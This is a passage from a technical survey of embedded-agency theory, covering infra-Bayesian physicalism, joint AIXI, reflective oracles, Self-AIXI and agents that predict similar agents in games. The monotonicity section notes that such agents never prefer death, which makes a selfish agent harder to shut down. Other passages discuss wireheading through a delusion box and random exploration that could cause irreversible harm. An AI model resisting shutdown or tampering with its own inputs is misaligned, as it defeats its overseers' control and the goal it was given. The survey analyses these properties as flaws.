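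Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor way to reason about the physical world, but they expect advanced systems to use it for claims about source code that must be nearly certain. They also point out that a probabilistic system, which Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the obstacle, suffers from almost the same procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares's own model still has a version of the boundary, since the agent makes one observation and takes one action per step. The model includes a probability that this arrangement breaks down in the next step, but it assigns a single fixed utility to whatever follows a breakdown.

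### Two problems for an agent inside its universe

Fallenstein and Soares's agent receives a complete definition of expected utility, so someone has to supply its beliefs and goals, as with Orseau and Ring's $\rho$. In 2015, Soares asked what an agent inside the world would have to learn and how to measure its success.

Solomonoff's theory answers both questions for a predictor outside the world. It considers every program $M$ that prints a sequence of bits, gives the predictor $A$ a score $S_M(A)$ for its predictions of that sequence, and combines the scores as

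$$\sum_M 2^{-\ell(M)}\,S_M(A).$$

Soares calls the corresponding problem for an embedded agent naturalized induction, and argues that no part of this formula carries over directly. Most programs describe worlds that don't contain the agent, and nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to contain one. The hypotheses should include the real world, but physicists have been wrong about what kind of world it is and may be again. It is also unclear how to score the agent, since it could improve its predictions by building a better sensor or by making its surroundings more predictable. The weights are uncertain too, because there is no standard way to measure how simple a possible reality is.

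Soares's second problem, interaction, is how such an agent can achieve its goals. In a game like the one with Rob's hot computer, an agent can easily take one prize from a box, or take all ten if it breaks a code. But the prizes are destroyed if a thermometer detects that the agent's computer is too hot, so whether it can win all ten depends on its hardware as well as its choice of action. Scoring the agent fairly requires knowing what it could have done. But a deterministic program in a deterministic world does only one thing, so scoring it again raises the problem of comparing actions that the agent will not take.

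The score should also depend on what happens in the world, not only on what the agent perceives. Soares considers the goal of producing as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. This definition is exact, but the agent's best model of the world might consist of quantum fields and contain no list of atoms. The problem of finding the diamond in such a model is called ontology identification. Hibbard's designer faced it when looking for the lamp in a learned program, and Soares leaves it open.

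### Which computations the universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a theory that addresses both of Soares's problems. It begins with a fault in hypotheses like AIXI's. The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so a hypothesis about an agent's percepts also needs a "bridge rule" that specifies where in the universe the agent is and how physical events become percepts. Kosoy and Appel think this rule is likely to be longer than the laws of physics.

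Bridge rules also distort the agent's judgement of what is simple. If someone throws a towel over its camera, every pixel turns black. This is simple to describe in terms of percepts, so a hypothesis that the world changes completely whenever all pixels are black needs only a few extra bits. The agent should therefore be quite unsure what will happen while the camera is covered. In terms of physics, the same hypothesis is very complicated, because the laws of nature would need an exception for one camera.

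Kosoy and Appel instead describe the world as a combination of physics and computation. Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set.

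Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all assignments of outputs to a finite collection of programs. Only one assignment is mathematically correct, but the agent may not know which. Let $\Phi$ be the set of physical states, which can be arrangements of atoms in one hypothesis and quantum fields in another. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of joint distributions over $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$, so it describes how the programs' outputs relate to the state of the world.

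The central construction, the bridge transform, determines which programs the universe runs. It adds a third element, $\alpha$, to each pair of an assignment $y$ and a physical state $x$. This $\alpha$ is the set of assignments that can't be distinguished from $y$ using information in the physical world. A program counts as running if and only if it has the same output in every assignment in $\alpha$, because the world then contains the information about its output.

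The transform of $\Theta$ is a set of distributions over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ in which $y$ always belongs to $\alpha$. A distribution is in the set if it meets the following condition for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$. After one replaces each $y$ by $s(y)$ and discards the triples in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, what remains must be compatible with $\Theta$, ignoring $\alpha$. Intuitively, one can change the outputs of programs that the universe isn't running without contradicting what the agent believes about physics.

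The simplest case has one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and a lamp that may depend on it.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Program outputs 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Program outputs 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Part common to both | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The common part adds up to 0.3. To that extent, the lamp would behave the same way whatever the program's output, so the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 0.3. In general, this upper limit is $1-d_{TV}$, where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or half the sum of their absolute differences. Here $d_{TV}=\tfrac12(0.7+0.7)=0.7$. The theory gives no lower limit, since the universe might be running the program in some detail nobody has examined.

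The construction doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. Kosoy explains that an agent can meaningfully ask whether the universe is running a program only if it is uncertain about the program's output in a way that no single probability distribution can express. If the output is already known, as with 2 + 2, the answer is always yes.

### Finding oneself and defining a goal

The agent in this theory knows its own program, $G$, which takes a history and returns an action. It finds itself wherever the universe runs $G$, so it needs no bridge rule. A hypothesis can predict that the universe contains no copy of the agent, one copy, or many. Hypotheses that predict the agent's existence have more influence on its choices, so it can count evolution's explanation of its origin as evidence for evolution. AIXI takes its own existence for granted and can't reason this way.

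To evaluate a policy, the theory assumes that $G$ follows it, but only after histories in which the universe also ran $G$ at every earlier step. The agent therefore isn't responsible for copies that someone created with false memories. Kosoy and Appel adopt this rule because an agent has to trust its memory to learn, so they set aside the forged memories that Orseau and Ring studied. They call the rule tentative because they have few results to support it.

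The agent's goal is a loss function $L(y,\alpha)$, which depends on the outputs of programs and on which programs the universe runs. It can't depend directly on physical states, because each hypothesis may describe them differently. For the diamond-maker, a designer chooses a theory of physics that defines "diamond" and writes a program that simulates that physics. The loss depends on which histories of the simulation the universe runs. If the designer's theory describes atoms but the real laws involve quantum fields, the bridge transform should still find the calculation about atoms in the behaviour of the fields. Kosoy and Appel don't yet know how to apply this method when the designer's theory is probabilistic.

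An agent with this goal would gain nothing by holding a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera, because the photograph doesn't make the universe run the right computation. A selfish agent, whose loss depends on its own percepts, would still want a delusion box. The theory lets a designer state goals about the world, but doesn't stop anyone from choosing a goal that leads to wireheading. It also seems to create a new loophole. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later article by Marcus Ogren, explains the underlying view as the claim that something exists if the universe runs a particular computation anywhere and in any way. A sufficiently detailed simulation of diamonds would then count as diamonds, which may not be what the designer wanted.

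Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI's broad prior does not already include this way of reasoning. One can describe a selfish physicalist agent as an ordinary separate agent with an unusual prior, but that prior would have to include the agent's source code, which AIXI does not have. A highly intelligent separate agent has a long description, so it would give this prior little weight and need a great deal of data to adopt it. An intelligent physicalist agent likewise gives little initial weight to a real boundary between itself and the world. If such a boundary exists and nothing else in the world simulates the agent, the theory evaluates policies as the ordinary loop does.

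### Preferences the theory could not express

In the original theory, additional computations in the universe can never increase the agent's loss. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It holds because the agent can never rule out that a program is running somewhere, and the agent prepares for the worst case. An agent that wants to prevent torture would have to assume that the torture may already be happening somewhere unobserved, so preventing a visible case would not improve its worst case. A preference against a computation therefore does not affect the agent's actions.

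In Kosoy's example, an agent cares only about the experiences of seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The principle requires that

$$L(\text{neither})\ \ge\ L(\text{red only})\ \ge\ L(\text{both}),$$

and likewise for green. The agent may like red more than green, but it can't prefer having no experience to seeing green. For any selfish agent, death is therefore the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. AIXI's designer could change its attitude to death by moving the zero of the reward scale, whereas these agents can never prefer death. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes a selfish agent harder to shut down.

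Their own formula for a selfish agent goes further. It considers only the copy with the best history, and assumes the worst continuation if that history breaks off. One happy copy and a thousand miserable ones are then as good as one happy copy alone. They call the formula somewhat arbitrary, but not the principle behind it.

Most people can imagine lives worse than death. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that the theory may contain a mistake. Another possibility is that people who prefer death to some lives are not certain that death is the end. Kosoy and Appel also consider accepting the principle. They expect that doing so would cause few serious mistakes in an AI system that learned its goal from a person, since the system would rarely have to choose between total destruction and something worse. But it might face that choice if it had two users,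 Alice and Bob, who disagreed. To satisfy both, it could create a separate world for each, and Alice's might contain things that Bob considers atrocities. In a review about a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions that remove the requirement, which it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier version. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the theory to quantum physics, which the 2021 version did not account for, but still calls the framework somewhat tentative.

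The theory has no obvious counterpart to AIXI. Kosoy and Appel measure an agent's intelligence by how rarely a randomly chosen policy does at least as well. They expect that computable agents can reach any finite score, but have not proved it, and the measure is not defined for uncomputable agents. They also did not prove how quickly a physicalist agent would learn. A later proposal aims for less, because irreversible mistakes mean that no agent can be guaranteed to learn about the physical universe. With enough computing power, an agent could still learn what programs output, as long as it can ignore the side effects of its own computation. In Soares's game with the thermometer, an agent that ignores those side effects loses all of its prizes.

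## AIXI variants that predict their own actions

Kosoy and Appel gave up AIXI's framework so that an agent could reason about its own program. AIXI's universal distribution assigns probabilities to percepts but takes the agent's actions as inputs. Less drastic proposals keep this distribution and extend it to actions as well, so the agent treats its own behaviour as part of the world and tries to predict it.

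### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to do this is to apply one universal distribution to the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Other researchers had usually assumed that it fails, but without proving it. Its beliefs are

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t),$$

where each hypothesis $\nu_i$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that predicts actions as well as percepts. To plan, the agent needs the probability of a percept given an action, which it finds by conditioning on the action. After history $h$,

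$$\xi_U(e_t\mid ha_t)=\sum_i w_i(ha_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid ha_t),\qquad w_i(ha_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha_t)}{\xi_U(ha_t)} .$$

A hypothesis now gains weight if it gave a high probability to $a_t$, the action the agent is considering. In AIXI, only percepts can change the weights.

This makes joint AIXI follow a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken. AIXI is causal in the sense of causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it would bring about and treats the choice as an intervention from outside.

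The two can disagree. Suppose a robot can take a path on the left or one on the right, and its hypotheses are as follows:

| | Robot intact | Robot damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the choice | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Predicted probability of going right | 0.01 | 1 |
| Reward on the right | 1 | 0 |
| Reward on the left | 0.6 | 0.6 |

AIXI does not use the second row, so it values the right-hand path at 0.99 and takes it. Joint AIXI conditions on going right, which gives the two hypotheses weights of $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$ and $0.01\times1=0.01$. It therefore assigns a probability of about one half to the robot being damaged, values the path at about 0.5 and goes left. Demski and Garrabrant's robot, which would turn right only after a cosmic ray had damaged it, made the same mistake.

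The disagreement arises because a single hypothesis can describe the agent and its environment together. If each hypothesis were a pair, with independent prior weights for the agent and the environment, an action would be evidence only about the agent. Wyeth and Hutter show that the percept predictions would then match AIXI's up to a constant factor. They also mention a hybrid that turns every joint hypothesis into an environment and then mixes these environments, so that actions no longer affect the weights. Up to a constant factor, the hybrid gives any sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's does.

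### A world that copies each action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's beliefs on one of the simplest possible environments. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same bit as the reward. AIXI's mixture learns this rule easily because it includes the copying environment as a hypothesis. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the agent's actions, which AIXI's do not.

The failure follows from the earlier result that the unnormalised universal distribution does not learn the repetition in some sequences where every second bit repeats the bit before it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes how to construct such a sequence by using the distribution's own predictions to choose the bits that aren't repeats. At infinitely many steps, the distribution then gives the repeated bit a probability below a fixed number less than 1.

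If the unrestricted bits are actions and the repeated bits are percepts, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the sequence of percepts goes to zero as the sequence grows. This is because the probability is a product in which infinitely many factors are below a constant less than 1. For example, a hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003. AIXI's mixture assigns the same percepts at least a fixed positive probability, however long the sequence becomes. Joint AIXI's distribution therefore does not dominate AIXI's, since dominance would require it to always assign percepts at least some constant fraction of the probability that AIXI's does. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's distribution doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either.

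Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one fixes the failure in deterministic environments, where a program can compute the next percept from the history. The theorem about normalised prediction then applies, so the probability of the correct next percept approaches 1 for any infinite sequence of actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open.

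Both results assume that an adversary may choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because Joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so no theorem guarantees that the agent can predict its own actions. The agent's actual behaviour might be much easier to predict, and it may never produce the sequences that would mislead it. In the copying environment, for example, a sensible agent would choose 1 every time, and the universal distribution easily learns an endless series of 1s.

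The positive result doesn't settle how joint AIXI behaves either, because it covers only percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. To choose well, the agent also has to know what other actions would have led to. Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to define a separate universal mixture for environments.

### Programs that ask about themselves

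Joint AIXI is not guaranteed to predict its own actions, because the process that produces them lies outside its hypothesis class. Giving the hypotheses a halting oracle enlarges the class but doesn't solve the problem, because predicting with the new mixture requires a stronger oracle. The same problem recurs with each stronger oracle.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, introduced a device that avoids this regress. That year, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used it to define reflective versions of Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) then proved a result about optimal policies that the earlier work had stated without proof.

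A reflective oracle takes a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and answers whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may give either answer at random.

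The last rule prevents contradictions. Consider a program with two lines:

1. Ask the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with a probability greater than ½.
2. If the answer is yes, output 0. If the answer is no, output 1.

Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle said yes with probability 0.7, the program would output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle should always say no. The oracle is consistent only if it says yes with probability ½, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to randomise.

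The oracle's answers are less constrained for programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never stops. The oracle answers as if the probability of 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. Other programs can find this number without running the program, by querying the oracle on whether the probability is above 0.5, then above 0.25, and so on. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the number to within about a thousandth.

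The oracle turns every semimeasure that such a program defines into an ordinary probability distribution, so reflective AIXI has no missing probability to interpret as death.

A reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide whether other programs stop, because randomised answers carry too little information. This weakness makes it possible to approximate one. The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct them, but Leike and colleagues found a search that does:

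1. List all possible queries.
2. At stage $k$, consider tables that answer the first $k$ queries with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$.
3. Run the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and reject any table that their outputs contradict.
4. Extend a surviving table to the next stage. If no extension survives, go back and try another table.

Each stage has finitely many tables, and since a reflective oracle exists, some series of extensions never fails. The search therefore abandons each stage only finitely many times, and the tables converge to the answers of a reflective oracle. This makes the oracle limit computable, although nobody can tell at any stage how close the current answers are to their limits.

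### An agent among its equals

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can simulate. Leike and colleagues prove that this class of environments contains a completed version of the agent's own mixture, and that a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy.

That policy relies on the oracle to choose between actions. Suppose that actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have values $V(\alpha)=0.8$ and $V(\beta)=0.5$. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

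$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\bigr)=0.65$$

and asks whether this probability is greater than ½. The answer is yes, so it takes $\alpha$. If the values were equal, the probability would be exactly ½ and the oracle could give either answer, but either action would then be optimal. Detecting ties made it harder to compute AIXI's policy than its values. Here the agent never needs to know that there is a tie.

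The hypothesis class therefore includes worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, so realizability holds in those worlds. Because the oracle is limit computable, an exactly optimal version of the agent is too. For AIXI, limit computability is guaranteed only for policies within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

Game theorists had looked for a class like this since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn each other's strategies in a repeated game. They proved that such players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The result requires a grain of truth, meaning that each player must give nonzero probability to the strategies the others actually use.

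Only small classes of strategies seemed to contain the best responses to beliefs about their own members. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players both do better if both cooperate, but each gains in any single round by defecting. One small class contains the strategies that cooperate until a set step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may fall outside it.

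A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play when the agents also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where player 1 wins if two coins show the same side and player 2 wins if they differ. With the dogmatic priors described earlier, player 1 might repeat heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 2 wins a third of the rounds and could win all of them, but it sticks with heads because it believes any change would probably bring zero reward forever.

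More exploration solves the problem. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, the probability that a given agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response approaches 1 in any computable game. As before, the agents learn only about situations that arise.

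*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends these results from two actions to any finite number. It also completes the argument for repeated games with known rules, where Leike and colleagues had appealed to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem without constructing the strategies it requires. Bayesian players in such games eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, with no added exploration and without knowing that the others are Bayesian.

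In unknown games, the players need not know at first that other players exist. The proof requires prior weights that sum to exactly one. Weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ generally sum to less than one, so Thompson sampling might not pick any hypothesis.

The result seems to conflict with a theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected value. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, exact ties almost never occur, and the players fail to learn each other's behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their games come from a countable class, which excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. There is also freedom in how the oracle completes programs that never stop, and this can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal.

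Reflective oracles also repair the prediction failure in the copying environment. Kusum proves that the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor learns to predict the repeated bits in every such sequence, however the other bits are generated. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis in which every percept copies the action and the action probabilities are the predictor's own forecasts. The ordinary class excludes this hypothesis because those forecasts are too hard to compute, but the reflective class contains it.

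Suppose this hypothesis has weight $2^{-20}$. It gives the actions the same probabilities as the predictor does, so those factors cancel in a comparison of the two. The product of the probabilities that the predictor gives to the copied bits is therefore always at least $2^{-20}$, so the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of ½ or less at most twenty times.

The theorem also covers random rules, which remain an open case for the ordinary predictor. If we treat the unrestricted bits as actions, the reflective predictor learns how any computable environment responds along the path the agent takes, even if an adversary chooses the actions. But Kusum's results concern prediction and do not show how an agent would act if it planned with these forecasts.

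### Prediction instead of planning

Reflective AIXI still plans by working out its best action in every future situation. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent in 2023 that predicts its future actions instead. Their Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and another mixture, $\zeta$, over policies it might turn out to have. After history $h$ it takes the action

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha),$$

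where $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$ is the expected reward from taking $a$ now if the agent's later actions follow the predictions of $\zeta$. AIXI's inner maximisations become averages, and only the current action is a maximisation. Wyeth and colleagues relate the design to practical systems that search through many possible plans and then train a model to imitate the results of the search. Self-AIXI does without the search entirely. They suggest that people plan in a similar way, since people make plans without knowing for certain what they will do.

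The agent's choice depends on how capable it expects to be. In the three-cycle example used to introduce AIXI, action 0 always gave a reward of ½, while action 1 gave a reward of 1 in the less probable environment and 0 in the more probable one.

| Prediction about later actions | Value of opening with 0 | Value of opening with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will choose optimally | 3/2 | 5/3 |
| The agent will toss a coin | 4/3 | 7/6 |

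An agent that expects to choose well takes action 1 first to find out which environment it is in, but one that expects to toss a coin takes action 0 first because it would not use that information.

If Self-AIXI could predict its own choices perfectly after every history, its policy would be optimal, because a policy is optimal if it always picks the best action given how it will act later. But the agent learns from experience only how it behaves in the histories that occur. The agent in the second row, for example, never learns how well it would have used the result of action 1.

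Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the proof. The proof assumed that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy, without giving an example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues gave one using a reflective oracle, which again lets the agent compare the values of its actions while staying inside the class. The proof also requires the agent to behave reasonably after histories it would not itself produce, and nobody has shown that even one combination of policies and environments meets this condition.

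*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes to avoid these assumptions by adding random exploration. With a small probability $\tau$, the agent ignores its calculation and picks any action with equal probability. The paper adapts a proof for a related agent to argue that this version of Self-AIXI comes within $\varepsilon$ of optimal performance in the long run. However, the agent never stops taking random actions, some of which could cause irreversible harm.

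Self-AIXI is evidential about its own future. When it considers skipping today's maintenance, it treats skipping as evidence that it will skip tomorrow's too. One equation in the 2023 paper leaves out this update. Taken literally, that equation would make the agent's current choice causal, but Wyeth and colleagues think the omission was probably unintended because it is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. In either version, the agent's initial beliefs about itself are independent of its initial beliefs about its environment, so its choice is not evidence about what other agents will choose.

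### Agents that resemble one another

Independence is a poor assumption when the environment contains similar agents. Two AI systems may be copies of the same model, or may have separately reached the same solution to a problem. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues design agents that can use such similarities. Each hypothesis an agent considers describes a whole universe, including how the agent and everything around it behave and learn. As in joint AIXI, the agent's own action can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world.

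The universal distribution gives more probability to universes whose agents are similar, because those universes have shorter descriptions. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. If agents and environments had independent priors, the probability that another agent runs exactly this program would be about $2^{-1000}$. A program for a universe can describe the agent once and use the description twice, which takes perhaps 20 extra bits, so the probability becomes about $2^{-20}$. If an unrelated agent would match each yes-or-no decision half the time, a copy becomes as likely as an unrelated agent after about twenty matching decisions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior over universes, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

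They use the twin prisoner's dilemma to show how this changes behaviour. An agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose that both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. Let $s$ be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. An evidential agent cooperates if

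$$3s > s+5(1-s)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s>\tfrac57 .$$

With an exact copy, $s=1$, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. A causal agent treats the copy's choice as unaffected by its own. If the copy cooperates with probability $p$, defecting yields an expected $1+4p$ and cooperating yields $3p$, so the agent defects whatever $p$ is. Two causal agents that are copies of each other therefore both defect and get 1 each.

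Earlier proposals for cooperation between similar agents often let each agent read the other's source code or gave it a score for how similar they are. Meulemans and colleagues' agents infer the similarity from experience. Whenever such similarities exist, these agents predict their surroundings better on average than agents with independent beliefs.

Meulemans and colleagues also define two new kinds of equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given the actual similarities between the agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be the best given that agent's beliefs about those similarities. They prove that their agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if the agents have a grain of truth, and they use reflective oracles to construct a universal version that meets this condition. Its hypotheses include all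 computable universes, and it can consistently predict other agents that are also predicting it.

The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose each twin believes that if it cooperated, the other would still defect. Both then defect, observe only mutual defection, and get no evidence against their belief. This seems to fit the definition of a subjective equilibrium, although both would gain by cooperating.

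Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential choice is rational for an embedded agent, because an agent that ignores its real similarity to another agent ignores information. But the robot that avoided the right-hand path also used all its information, and it lost reward as a result. The twins' case differs because one program produces both choices, while the robot's turn to the right would only be a symptom of damage that had already happened. A causal theorist would say that each twin's choice is also only a symptom, since neither choice affects the other. The universal distribution gives the probability of a result given an action, but it does not determine whether an agent should choose by that probability.

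Meulemans and colleagues regard their agents as useful models of current systems built on foundation models, which also predict actions and percepts together. In practice, developers usually use the predictive model only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, not to forecast how other agents will change.

### An ideal Bayesian inside the world

Reflective AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that no agent inside its world could be an ideal Bayesian. Its hypotheses include worlds with machines that run reflective AIXI, and it updates its beliefs about those worlds by Bayes's rule. The argument for embedded agency can suggest that this is impossible, because the agent's beliefs would have to include a complete description of a world that contains those same beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, mainly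 because the agent is limit computable.

The counterexample works only in a world that contains a reflective oracle. No program can compute such an oracle, so a computable universe can contain approximations of reflective AIXI but not the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has to reason with a computer smaller than her world, and the theorems about reflective AIXI don't apply to any approximation she could run. Wyeth and Hutter call the assumption of unlimited computation a serious limitation. They don't know how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement. Like the agents that ran on an external device, it doesn't need to make its program faster.

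Reflective AIXI also keeps AIXI's treatment of actions. Leike and colleagues treat actions as inputs to the environment, so the distribution that predicts percepts does not predict actions. The agent can represent a computer that runs its program, but nothing in its formula identifies that computer's output with its own choices. It may therefore need the same help as AIXI with the anvil problem, such as pain signals or the off-policy rule. Meulemans and colleagues include the agent's actions in their universes, but their universal agent also relies on a reflective oracle.

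A further difficulty is that many different oracles satisfy the definition. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and avoid a collision only if both keep left or both keep right. Each driver's program queries the oracle about whether the other will keep left with a probability greater than ½, and keeps left if the answer is yes. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent, since both drivers then keep left. An oracle that always answers no, or one that tosses a coin for each answer, is also consistent. If the drivers use different oracles, they may collide even though each follows its own oracle correctly.

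The theorems about games therefore assume that all players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general. It is more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. In that case, the convergence results should still hold even if the real environment uses no oracle, as long as the environment belongs to the hypothesis class. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might also share something like an oracle. Agents whose designers never communicated would have no obvious reason to share one.
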